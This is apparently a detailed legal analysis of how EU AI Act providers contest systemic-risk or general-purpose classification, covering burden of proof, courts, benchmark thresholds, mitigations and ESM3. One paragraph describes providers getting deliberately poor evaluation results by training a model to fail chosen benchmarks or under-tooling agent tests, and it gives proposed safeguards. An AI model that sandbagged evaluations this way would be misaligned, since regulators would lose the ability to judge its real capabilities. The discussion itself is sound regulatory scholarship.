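The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP bears the burden of proof. The law presumes from the amount of compute that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, so the model stays there if the evidence is inconclusive. To designate a model under Annex XIII, the Commission must justify its conclusion, and inconclusive evidence should keep the model out of the class. After designation, the burden moves to the provider, which must find new reasons before it can ask for a reassessment.

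| How the model enters the class | Who must show what | When the duties begin | Reopening the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes 10^25 FLOP | The provider must show that the model presents no systemic risk | When the model meets the condition | No express procedure after a rejection |
| The Commission designates it under Annex XIII | The Commission must show equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider | Request after six months, with new reasons |
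| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | The Commission must show that the provider should have notified | When the model met the condition | No express procedure |

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, points out that a provider above the threshold can contest its status at once, in the notice itself, while a designated provider must wait at least six months to request a reassessment. Designation is less harsh than this difference suggests, because Article 41 of the Charter should give the provider a chance to respond before the Commission designates its model, and the provider can go to court as soon as the decision arrives.

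Over a longer period, the designated provider may be better off. Its model will fall behind as competitors release stronger ones, and every six months the provider can cite their progress as a new reason for reassessment. A provider whose model is above the threshold has no equivalent right. The Commission compares that model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the procedure helps a model that is already behind at that point. If a model led at release and fell behind later, as GPT-4 did, its provider could ask the Commission to reassess it, but Article 52 would not oblige the Commission to do so.

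The legislators may have expected the Commission to solve this problem by raising the threshold for everyone, which would release old models without individual requests. As long as the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25, the gap will remain and affect more models each year.

### Going to the EU courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to recital 169 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company usually challenges a decision by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It files the action with the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, normally within two months of receiving the decision. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

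The provider could argue that the Commission misread Article 52, got its facts wrong, failed to give adequate reasons or denied it a proper hearing. Overturning the technical judgement would be harder, because EU judges generally look for manifest errors in complex assessments and leave the Commission some discretion. They have full power to substitute their own view only when they review a fine.

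A provider needs a decision to challenge before it can go to court. If it notifies the Commission without submitting arguments, its model gets systemic-risk status automatically under the Act, and there may be no decision to annul. A provider that wants a court to review its status should therefore submit arguments and obtain a rejection. A draft rejection would not normally be enough, because it is a preparatory step.

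Disputes over which acts a company can challenge are common. The General Court's *Apple Inc v European Commission* (2026) concerned three actions connected with Apple's designation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on large online platforms. The Commission argued that two were inadmissible, and the court postponed its ruling on admissibility until the final judgment.

If the Commission never answers, the provider can sue for failure to act under Article 265 of the same treaty. The provider must first call on the Commission to decide. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue. If the provider wins, the Commission must reach a decision, but it could still decide against the provider.

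A provider would gain less from having a rejection annulled than from having a designation annulled. A designation under Annex XIII places the model in the class, so the model leaves the class if the court annuls the designation. A rejection only confirms a status that already follows from the compute threshold. If the court annuls the rejection, the arguments go back to the Commission, the presumption still applies, and the duties presumably continue until the Commission makes a new decision.

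Going to court does not suspend the duties either. The provider can ask for interim relief, but it must show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. Compliance costs will rarely be enough, since EU judges usually consider financial loss something that can be compensated later.

Competitors and civil society groups have a weaker position. To challenge a decision accepting another company's arguments, they would first have to learn that the decision exists, and would then normally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

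A final ruling may also come too late to be much use, since the provider might no longer be selling the model. Apple filed the earliest of its three cases in 2023, and the General Court ruled on 8 July 2026, more than two and a half years later. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, the leading models would gain about 1.4 points in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

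## What the provider has to prove

A provider that files arguments with its notice can win in two ways. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, so the presumption drawn from its compute is wrong (the capability argument). Or it can concede that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk (the no-risk argument). The Commission has explained in some detail how it will judge the capability argument, but for the no-risk argument it has done little more than name one ground it will not accept.

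### From compute to capability to risk

In the European Commission's text of Article 51, a model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and a model with those capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. A provider making the capability argument claims that its model lacks these capabilities despite its training compute, while one making the no-risk argument claims that its model poses no systemic risk even if it has them.

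The wording of Article 52(2) fits the no-risk argument better. It applies to the provider of a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, not passing a compute figure. The provider must show that "although it meets that requirement" the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". On a literal reading, a provider that uses the article has already conceded that its model is among the most advanced.

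The Commission bases the capability argument on the definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities cannot present a systemic risk under the Act. The Commission considers this argument appropriate when a provider thinks the presumption is not well founded for its model. This interpretation stretches the wording, but it is hard to avoid, because a presumption that nobody could contest would simply be a rule, and Article 52(2) is the Act's only procedure for contesting it. Heim and Koessler also thought the exception made most sense for models that enter the class through their compute, because compute is a crude proxy for risk.

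The recitals combine the two steps. Under recital 111, on the European Commission's website, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, and recital 112 in Mishcon's copy is similar. This makes no difference to a provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because such a model would not qualify under either the two-step or the combined version. But the recitals make it harder to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, because under them high capability is itself a sign of that risk.

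### How strong the case must be

Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission restates this test for the capability argument, saying it will look for sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, but it matches the test in the Digital Markets Act, which the EU courts have already interpreted.

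Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than demonstrating the opposite, but the word "manifestly" removes much of the difference. Suppose a provider's tests place its model behind the weakest of the leading models by less than the margin of error. That result raises a doubt about the presumption, but not a manifest one, so the model would probably stay in the class.

A provider could object that guidelines cannot make a legal test stricter than the law. The Commission would point out that Article 52(2) already contains the words "exceptionally" and "demonstrate". The wording of Article 52(3) helps the provider slightly more. It requires the Commission to reject arguments when they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider could not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. The more natural reading is that both phrases describe the same failure. On a strict reading,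 however, both failures are necessary, so the Commission would not have to reject a well-supported case that fell just short of proof.

The Commission also gives the provider the "burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption. That phrase alone describes a duty to produce evidence, but under Article 52(3) the provider must also persuade the Commission. The Commission does not have to test the model or identify any danger in it. Putting the burden on the provider makes sense for facts about the model, which the provider knows best, but less sense for the comparison with competitors, since a small company knows only what its rivals have published.

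### The evidence

Under the guidelines, a provider making the capability argument should present what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast may come from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains a series of smaller models, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the full-size model.

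The European Commission "strongly" advises providers to add other information that bears on capability:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and which training techniques it used;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the tools the model is likely to use, and its context length, which is how much text it can take into account at once.

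These details help the Commission check whether a forecast is believable. A low predicted score would look suspicious for a model with unusually good data and a long reinforcement learning stage. Tools and context length matter because a model that can run code and keep track of a long project may have abilities that a question-and-answer test would miss.

The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The relationship that Ho and colleagues measured suggests that, with the same methods, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 0.04 points more capable than one exactly at the threshold, which is less than a month of progress at the frontier. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP the difference is about 0.5 points, or eleven months. A provider just above the threshold therefore has a much easier case than one at twenty times that level. This counts compute twice, first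 in creating the presumption and again in judging the rebuttal. That is reasonable as long as other evidence can outweigh compute, because a very large training run makes a weak model less likely.

### Where the most advanced models end

Without a delegated act on benchmarks, no official test separates models with high-impact capabilities from the rest. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested one in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it without adopting its conclusions. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. It gave each benchmark a weight:

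| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

A model's score is the weighted sum of its results, written as fractions (70% becomes 0.70), minus 5.25. The example threshold is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval would score 0.78 and fall below that line. A gain of eight percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone, to 50%, would raise its score to 1.04 and put it above the line.

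Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed testing in stages to spare providers of weaker models the expense of the full set of tests. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage had cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. They called these percentages illustrative. They also wanted a final stage with longer software and machine-learning tasks, but their formula leaves these tasks out.

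The method can rank models, but it cannot determine how many of them count as "the most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. They mention OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as alternatives to GPT-4o, and a stronger reference model would let more providers succeed in their rebuttals. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models. A provider whose model ranked fifteenth would lose its case if the Commission counted the top 20 as the most advanced, but might win easily if it counted only the top five. The guidelines specify neither a number of models nor a margin, which is probably their largest gap for anyone preparing a rebuttal.

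The Commission would also have to guard against deliberately poor results, because a provider trying to leave the class wants low scores. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or run an agent test with inadequate tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the commercial embarrassment of a low score would discourage this. They also suggest banning training on the test questions and letting the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets much better performance using the provider's stated method. These safeguards would not help with a forecast for a model that does not exist yet.

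### A comparison point that moves

The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase, and compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Heim and Koessler read the definition the same way before the guidelines existed. They argued that if the legislators had meant the leading models of a particular date, legal certainty would have required them to name the date.

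Suppose, for illustration, that the Commission counted every model within 0.5 points of the leader on Ho and colleagues' scale as one of the most advanced. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in 2025. A model scoring 2.3 and notified then would be 0.35 points behind, so its provider's case would fail. A year later, at the usual pace of progress, the leader would score about 3.2. An equally capable model notified at that point would be 0.9 points behind, and its provider would have a good case.

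Both models could then be on the market together, equally capable and risky, with only the older one in the class. The older model's provider has no right to a fresh decision after a rejection, so it would depend on the Commission's willingness to reconsider. The provider could at least argue that the Commission was treating like cases differently.

Early notification makes the comparison stricter because, under the guidelines' wording, the Commission compares the expected model with the leading models at the time of notification. If a provider notifies before training and releases the model eight months later, the leaders will have gained nearly 0.4 points in the meantime. A model that will be well behind the frontier at release may therefore look close to it at notification. The provider cannot avoid this by waiting, because it must notify within two weeks of knowing that the model will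 pass the threshold.

Regular updates to the test would at least keep the comparison current. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, so that older models would no longer be covered as the cut-off rose. They would also retire a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its maximum, because it could no longer be used to distinguish between them. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had reached that point.

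Whether older models should leave the class at all depends on what the class is for. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe a "moving target problem": a model loses its status when stronger ones appear, although its own risks and uses are unchanged. If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon in 2025, it can still do so in 2027. Erben and colleagues are more reassuring about older models because they argue that society adapts. Defences improve, sometimes with the help of newer AI, so a capability that was dangerous at first may become less so. They thought that many previous-generation models above 10^25 FLOP probably posed no systemic risk. Their argument seems plausible for online fraud, where defenders can respond quickly, but less so for biological weapons. The capability argument does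 not distinguish between these cases, because it is only about how a model compares with the leading ones.

### What could support the no-risk argument

The European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may, in rare cases, present no systemic risk. It gives no example of such a model and lists no evidence that would prove the absence of systemic risk. The "manifestly" test appears in the guidelines only for the capability argument, so a provider making the no-risk argument has to rely on the Act itself.

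Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of reach, harm and spread along the value chain. A provider might therefore try to disprove that risk by arguing that few people will use the model, that the model cannot cause serious harm, or that no other companies will build on it.

Limited reach is the easiest of these to document. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also published by the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and discusses risks that arise from wide use, such as the effects of a model's biases. A model with very few users would score low on such a measure. But showing that a model has few users is not enough, because Article 3(65) mentions reach and harmful effects as alternatives, and a single user with a sufficiently capable model might cause a disaster.

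Showing that the model cannot cause serious harm is much harder. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025 for complying with the Act, specifies four systemic risks, which the Commission also gives as examples. A provider that showed its model was weak in biology would still have to deal with loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. A model among the best at programming will usually be good at finding security flaws too, and one that writes and reasons well can probably persuade people.

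The provider would also be trying to prove the absence of risk in a system that nobody fully understands yet. According to Recital 111, a model's full capabilities may become known only after its release. The no-risk argument may therefore be legally available but nearly impossible to win in practice, at least for a model that can do a wide range of tasks, as every general-purpose model must.

### Why mitigations do not count

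Mitigation is the only ground the European Commission expressly excludes. A provider cannot have its model removed from the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards it has installed or plans to install, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating under Article 55. The safeguards count towards that duty.

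If a company could take its model out of the systemic-risk class because its filters block requests about weapons, it would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain or test those filters. It could then weaken them to save money or please customers, and the risk would return. The problem is worse with open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters and may be able to train away its refusals.

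The Commission could instead accept the arguments on condition that the safeguards stay in place. It already requires a provider to notify it again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, as they would if the provider removed a filter. However, users can also find ways around a filter that the provider has left unchanged. The Commission would most likely learn of this through the model evaluations and incident reports that Article 55 requires, but acceptance would exempt the provider from both requirements. This is a good reason to exclude filters and refusals, which need continuing attention.

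The rule is less convincing for measures that change what a model knows. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the material. The Commission invites information about data curation when a provider makes the capability argument, but if the provider makes the no-risk argument, the Commission could call the same step a mitigation and disregard it. Another company might leave out virology because it is building a model for programmers. The two models could be nearly identical, and it would be strange if the company that acted for safety reasons had the weaker case.

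A better test would be whether the risk returns when the provider stops doing something. A filter fails that test because the provider can switch it off. A gap in the model's knowledge comes closer to passing, since someone would have to train the model further to fill it, although a model with internet access could look the material up. Restricted access would also fail. A model offered only to a few approved laboratories has a small reach, but the provider can open it to everyone the next day.

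Heim and Koessler expected that a provider could drop the precautionary security measures it had already taken once it proved its case. Dropping them is safe only if they were not the reason for the low risk, and the exclusion of mitigations is meant to ensure this.

### Is systemic risk separate from capability?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh challenge the Commission's approach more fundamentally. They regard high-impact capabilities as necessary for systemic-risk status but not sufficient. If such capabilities were sufficient, they argue, every leading model would have that status, even one that could not cause systemic harm.

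Their example is a model with "near-perfect guardrails", which on their reading might fall outside the class despite leading the field. Under the guidelines it would stay in the class, because guardrails are mitigations. The guidelines do not settle this conflict, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Recital 111 supports the Commission, stating that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear ones. Article 52(2) also weakens the case for an extra requirement, because it already provides an exception for a capable model that poses no systemic risk. But that exception would be pointless if capability and systemic risk were the same, so Hacker and colleagues are right that the Act separates them. The disagreement is about whether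 the absence of systemic risk is a rare exception or part of the ordinary test.

For a provider above 10^25 FLOP, the burden would probably not move much. Article 52(2) would still require it to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. What would change is the kind of evidence that could succeed, and this depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

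- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models pose the same categories of risk.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk need only arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. This would bring in problems such as false statements and discrimination.

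They would prefer a broader definition but think the reading based on the level of risk fits the current law best. Under that reading, a provider could support the no-risk argument by testing how much its model helps people with a simulated attack, compared with an older, freely available model. If the difference was small for every serious risk, the provider could argue that its model added no risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission has not endorsed this kind of evidence, but the guidelines do not rule it out, provided the result does not depend on safeguards.

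Hacker and colleagues want legislators to stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models because weaker ones can also do widespread harm, not because they want to help large providers escape the extra duties. The Act would then state separately which models have those duties, using criteria such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. These criteria would openly be policy choices, made to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement. A provider could still dispute whether its model met them, but would no longer have to argue about whether a model just behind the leaders was one of "the most advanced".

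### A model at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans a language model with 120 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. For a large dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the guidelines approximate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. The total is 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the Commission, and it decides to contest the classification before training starts.

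It would be unwise to rely on the no-risk argument. The model will be able to write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and its main protection will be refusal training, which does not count. The capability argument is more promising, and the company could file the following evidence:

| Evidence | How it helps | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| A compute estimate of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | The model is only just above the threshold | The estimate does not reflect the quality of the data or methods |
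| Results from smaller models, the largest trained with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | They allow a forecast of the full model's scores | The forecast extends the trend a hundredfold |
| Forecast scores next to the published scores of the leading models | They show how far behind the model will be | The company chose the benchmarks, and test settings differ |
| A plan for text only, a short context and no tools | The model will be less able to carry out long tasks alone | Customers can add tools, and an update could extend the context |
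| A description of the data and the later training stages | The company plans little reinforcement learning | Plans change, and careful data selection can make the model stronger |

The largest of the smaller models could have 12 billion parameters and be trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, which would use 1% of the full run's compute. A company can afford that. However, Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on individual ones. The full-size model could match its forecast overall and still be unexpectedly good at, say, finding software flaws.

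Later training is another weak point. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, this model would be equivalent to one trained with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The leading models benefit from such improvements too, so the company would not automatically catch up. But the Commission would want to know why a company that can afford this much pre-training plans to do so little afterwards.

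The outcome would depend mostly on how far the company expects its model to be behind the leader, and on how uncertain that forecast is. If it expects a gap of 0.9 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, give or take 0.3, the model would be at least 0.6 points behind, which is more than a year. That could manifestly call the presumption into question. If it expects a gap of 0.4 points with the same uncertainty, the model might be only 0.1 points, or two months, behind, and the company would probably lose.

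Until training ends, even an honest company cannot know the model's actual benchmark scores, which skills will depart from the trend, or how well the later training will work. The compute total is also uncertain. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so an estimate of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from about 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25, and the final total might be below the threshold.

Article 52(2) requires providers to present their arguments against the presumption with the notification, when the evidence is weakest. Erben and colleagues proposed notification in stages instead, with a first notice when the company commits its computing resources, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. Under the current rule, the Commission could partly make up for the early timing by accepting a good forecast and relying on the duty to notify again if the finished model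 performs much better than predicted. If it refused to accept any forecast as sufficient, few providers that notify on time could rebut the presumption before training.

The company could also avoid the dispute by training on 13.5 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion, which would bring the total to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the model would lose about 0.05 points of capability, or roughly a month of progress at the frontier. The company would have to keep later training very short to stay below the threshold, but it would not have to prove anything to the Commission.

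## How the guidelines decide which models are general-purpose

A company that trims its training run to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the systemic-risk duties, but it still has the ordinary duties on copyright and training data and, unless the open-source exemption applies, on documentation. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission recognises using a compute figure a hundred times lower than the systemic-risk threshold. The systemic-risk class in Article 51 also covers only general-purpose models, so a model that can do just one narrow job falls outside it even if its training took 10^26 FLOP.

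### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", though the recital does not specify how much data is "large". In self-supervised training, a model predicts hidden parts of its data, such as the next word in a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

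The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a draft from April 2025, proposed to fill this gap with a training compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure can cover both halves of the recital. A model above the threshold that could generate text or images would be presumed general-purpose, and a model below it would be presumed not to be, but evidence could rebut either presumption.

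In the final guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP and made it part of an "indicative criterion", which suggests how a model should be classified but does not decide it. A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission emphasizes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower, but flexible enough to qualify.

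The change from a presumption to an indicative criterion probably matters in a dispute. Article 51(2) creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Act has no similar presumption that a model is general-purpose, and non-binding guidelines can hardly shift the burden of proof. A provider that disputes that its model is general-purpose can therefore argue directly from the definition in Article 3(63). To fine the provider, the Commission would presumably have to show that the model met that definition.

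### The reference models

The AI Office derived its draft figure from four unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later dropped the two with the least compute and added six others. It explained in a footnote that academic groups or research non-profits had trained the earlier models below 10^23 FLOP purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

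These are the eight models in the final annex, in order of compute:

| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B, images | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 10^23 |
| C, language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
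| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| H, language | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission calculates Model A's training compute as six operations × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, or 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is below the threshold, even though the Commission uses Model A to help justify that threshold and the model has nearly four times the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters but is above the threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as much data as Model A.

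Model B narrowly exceeds the threshold. In the draft, the AI Office estimated its compute at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that the chips ran at 56% of their rated speed. The Commission assumed 50%, which gives about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. At 46%, the estimate would have fallen just below the threshold.

The Commission's reason for dropping the two research models is sensible, since the Act is about models that companies put on the market, but it explains only part of the tenfold increase. The newly added language models also reflect a shift toward training small models on more data. For a model with a billion parameters, the draft figure corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens and the final one to about 17 trillion. One of the dropped models was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while the new ones with published token counts were trained on 10 to 36 trillion.

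Basing the threshold on typical training compute could cause problems later. If companies keep training small models on more data, typical compute will rise, and by the same reasoning the threshold should rise too. But better training methods are a reason to lower it.

Even the higher figure covers many models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The 201 models are nearly seven times as many as it had found above 10^25 FLOP that April. Some will be too specialised to qualify, and developers may never offer others in the EU.

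### Exceptions in both directions

The Commission's European Commission FAQ states that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that fails it is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. The guidelines illustrate this with a series of invented models, including these:

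| What the model does | Compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of it | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text, but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes, its output is text | No, if that is all it does well |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | No, if that is all it does well |
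| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, it generates no language, images or video from text | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, for the same reason | No |

The transcription and music models show why the type of output is a rough guide. Both produce language, but neither can answer a question or draft a letter. The chess and weather models are also not general-purpose, but the criterion already excludes them, and their narrow range of tasks only confirms it.

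The Commission calls it exceptional for a model to meet the criterion without being general-purpose, yet by its own account six of its nine examples of out-of-scope models do. Two of the six are models that sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them. They should not count as meeting the criterion, which covers image models only if they generate images from text. The draft criterion covered any model that generated images, and the Commission seems to have kept its earlier reasoning when it narrowed the criterion.

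The final guidelines give no example of the exception under which a model that fails the criterion can still count as general-purpose. The draft's example was a speech model that matched general-purpose text models on benchmarks, but the criterion now includes speech. The exception will probably matter more as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year for the most capable models. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in July 2025 would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP by December 2026. Their estimate may not hold for small models, but developers can't safely assume that a model below the threshold isn't general-purpose, especially since the final text no longer presumes that such models lack generality.

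### What the number adds

If a model's abilities can override the compute figure in either direction, the definition would, at least in principle, classify models the same way without it. This raises the question of why the Commission needs a figure.

The Commission replies that many developers have to work out whether they are covered, and they need a test that is simple to check. It considered it unfeasible to list the required tasks and capabilities precisely. A developer can estimate compute with one multiplication, without running a benchmark or commissioning a legal opinion on the meaning of "significant generality". A company that trains a 3-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens uses about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold, and can usually conclude that the model is not covered. One that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of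 general text uses about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and should prepare to comply with the duties.

This is a good argument for most developers, but it helps least with specialised models, whose status is hardest to judge. In the draft, the AI Office thought that a model trained only on code could fall outside the definition of general-purpose, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped that example from the final guidelines and added a footnote saying that text includes code. A company with a large coding model now knows that the model meets the criterion, but it still cannot tell whether writing, explaining and repairing software counts as one task or a wide range of them.

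Article 52 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model a procedure that ends in a reasoned decision, but developers have no comparable procedure for finding out whether a model counts as general-purpose. A developer that considers its model too narrow to qualify does not comply with the duties, and learns whether the Commission agrees only if the AI Office looks into the model. Such disagreements may well stay informal. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

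### ESM3 and the language requirement

The emphasis on language has its most serious consequences in biology. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a model that works with the sequence, three-dimensional structure and function of proteins. A user can specify any mixture of the three, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes and colleagues used it to design a bright fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the general-purpose threshold.

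*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* makes a two-step argument for covering ESM3 under the Act. First, ESM3 fits the wording of Article 3(63). Other software can build on it, and it performs several distinct tasks: generating new proteins, predicting their structure, finding sequences that fold into a given shape, and labelling what proteins do. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than recital 98 requires, and it was trained by self-supervision. The Act does not explicitly require generality to extend beyond one field.

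The second step is designation. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and recital 110 refers to lower barriers to weapons development. To show that the danger is real, the paper divides a biological attack into seven stages and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, from designing an agent to weaponising it.

The paper concedes that the current guidelines exclude ESM3, which does not generate human language and closely resembles the Commission's example of a model of "physical systems". This weakens the paper's case less than it seems to, because the guidelines are not binding and the Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose through the exception for models that fail the criterion.

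The greater difficulty is in the first step. If many tasks within a single field are enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind, storms and temperature might also be general-purpose, as might a model that plays hundreds of video games. The paper needs a way to distinguish protein design from these cases but does not give one. Recital 98 would cover all of them if they were large enough and trained by self-supervision, which suggests that the legislators had language models in mind. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII is better evidence of their intent, but it could equally refer to a general-purpose model that can also read DNA.

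The paper also attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of the model, which is its focus and which anyone can download, but Hayes and colleagues give that total for the largest version. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, also pairs the figure with 98 billion parameters. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists a training set of 771 billion tokens for the open version. One pass through all of it would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold. So the version that is easiest to misuse fails the criterion on both compute and language, while the larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

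The developers also excluded virus data and some proteins of dangerous organisms from the open version's training set. This weakens the claim that this version would help someone design a pathogen, though misuse remains possible. The paper acknowledges that its ratings of the seven steps are subjective and that no experiment has validated them. A designation also requires a model to be equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models, and being the best at protein design does not make it equivalent.

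Designating ESM3 under the current text is the quickest remedy the paper discusses, and the paper proposes combining it with new guidelines that recognise generality within a field. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own. A third option is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. This would take much longer but fits the concern better, because ESM3 is worrying for what it might do in biology, which has little to do with its range of tasks.

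### Testing for generality directly

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring generality itself instead of inferring it from compute. Theirs is another of the external studies that the Joint Research Centre published without adopting their conclusions. They start from 14 abilities in research on human and artificial intelligence and select four as the most relevant:

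- finding relevant information;
- understanding and expressing ideas;
- learning and forming abstractions;
- reasoning with logic and numbers.

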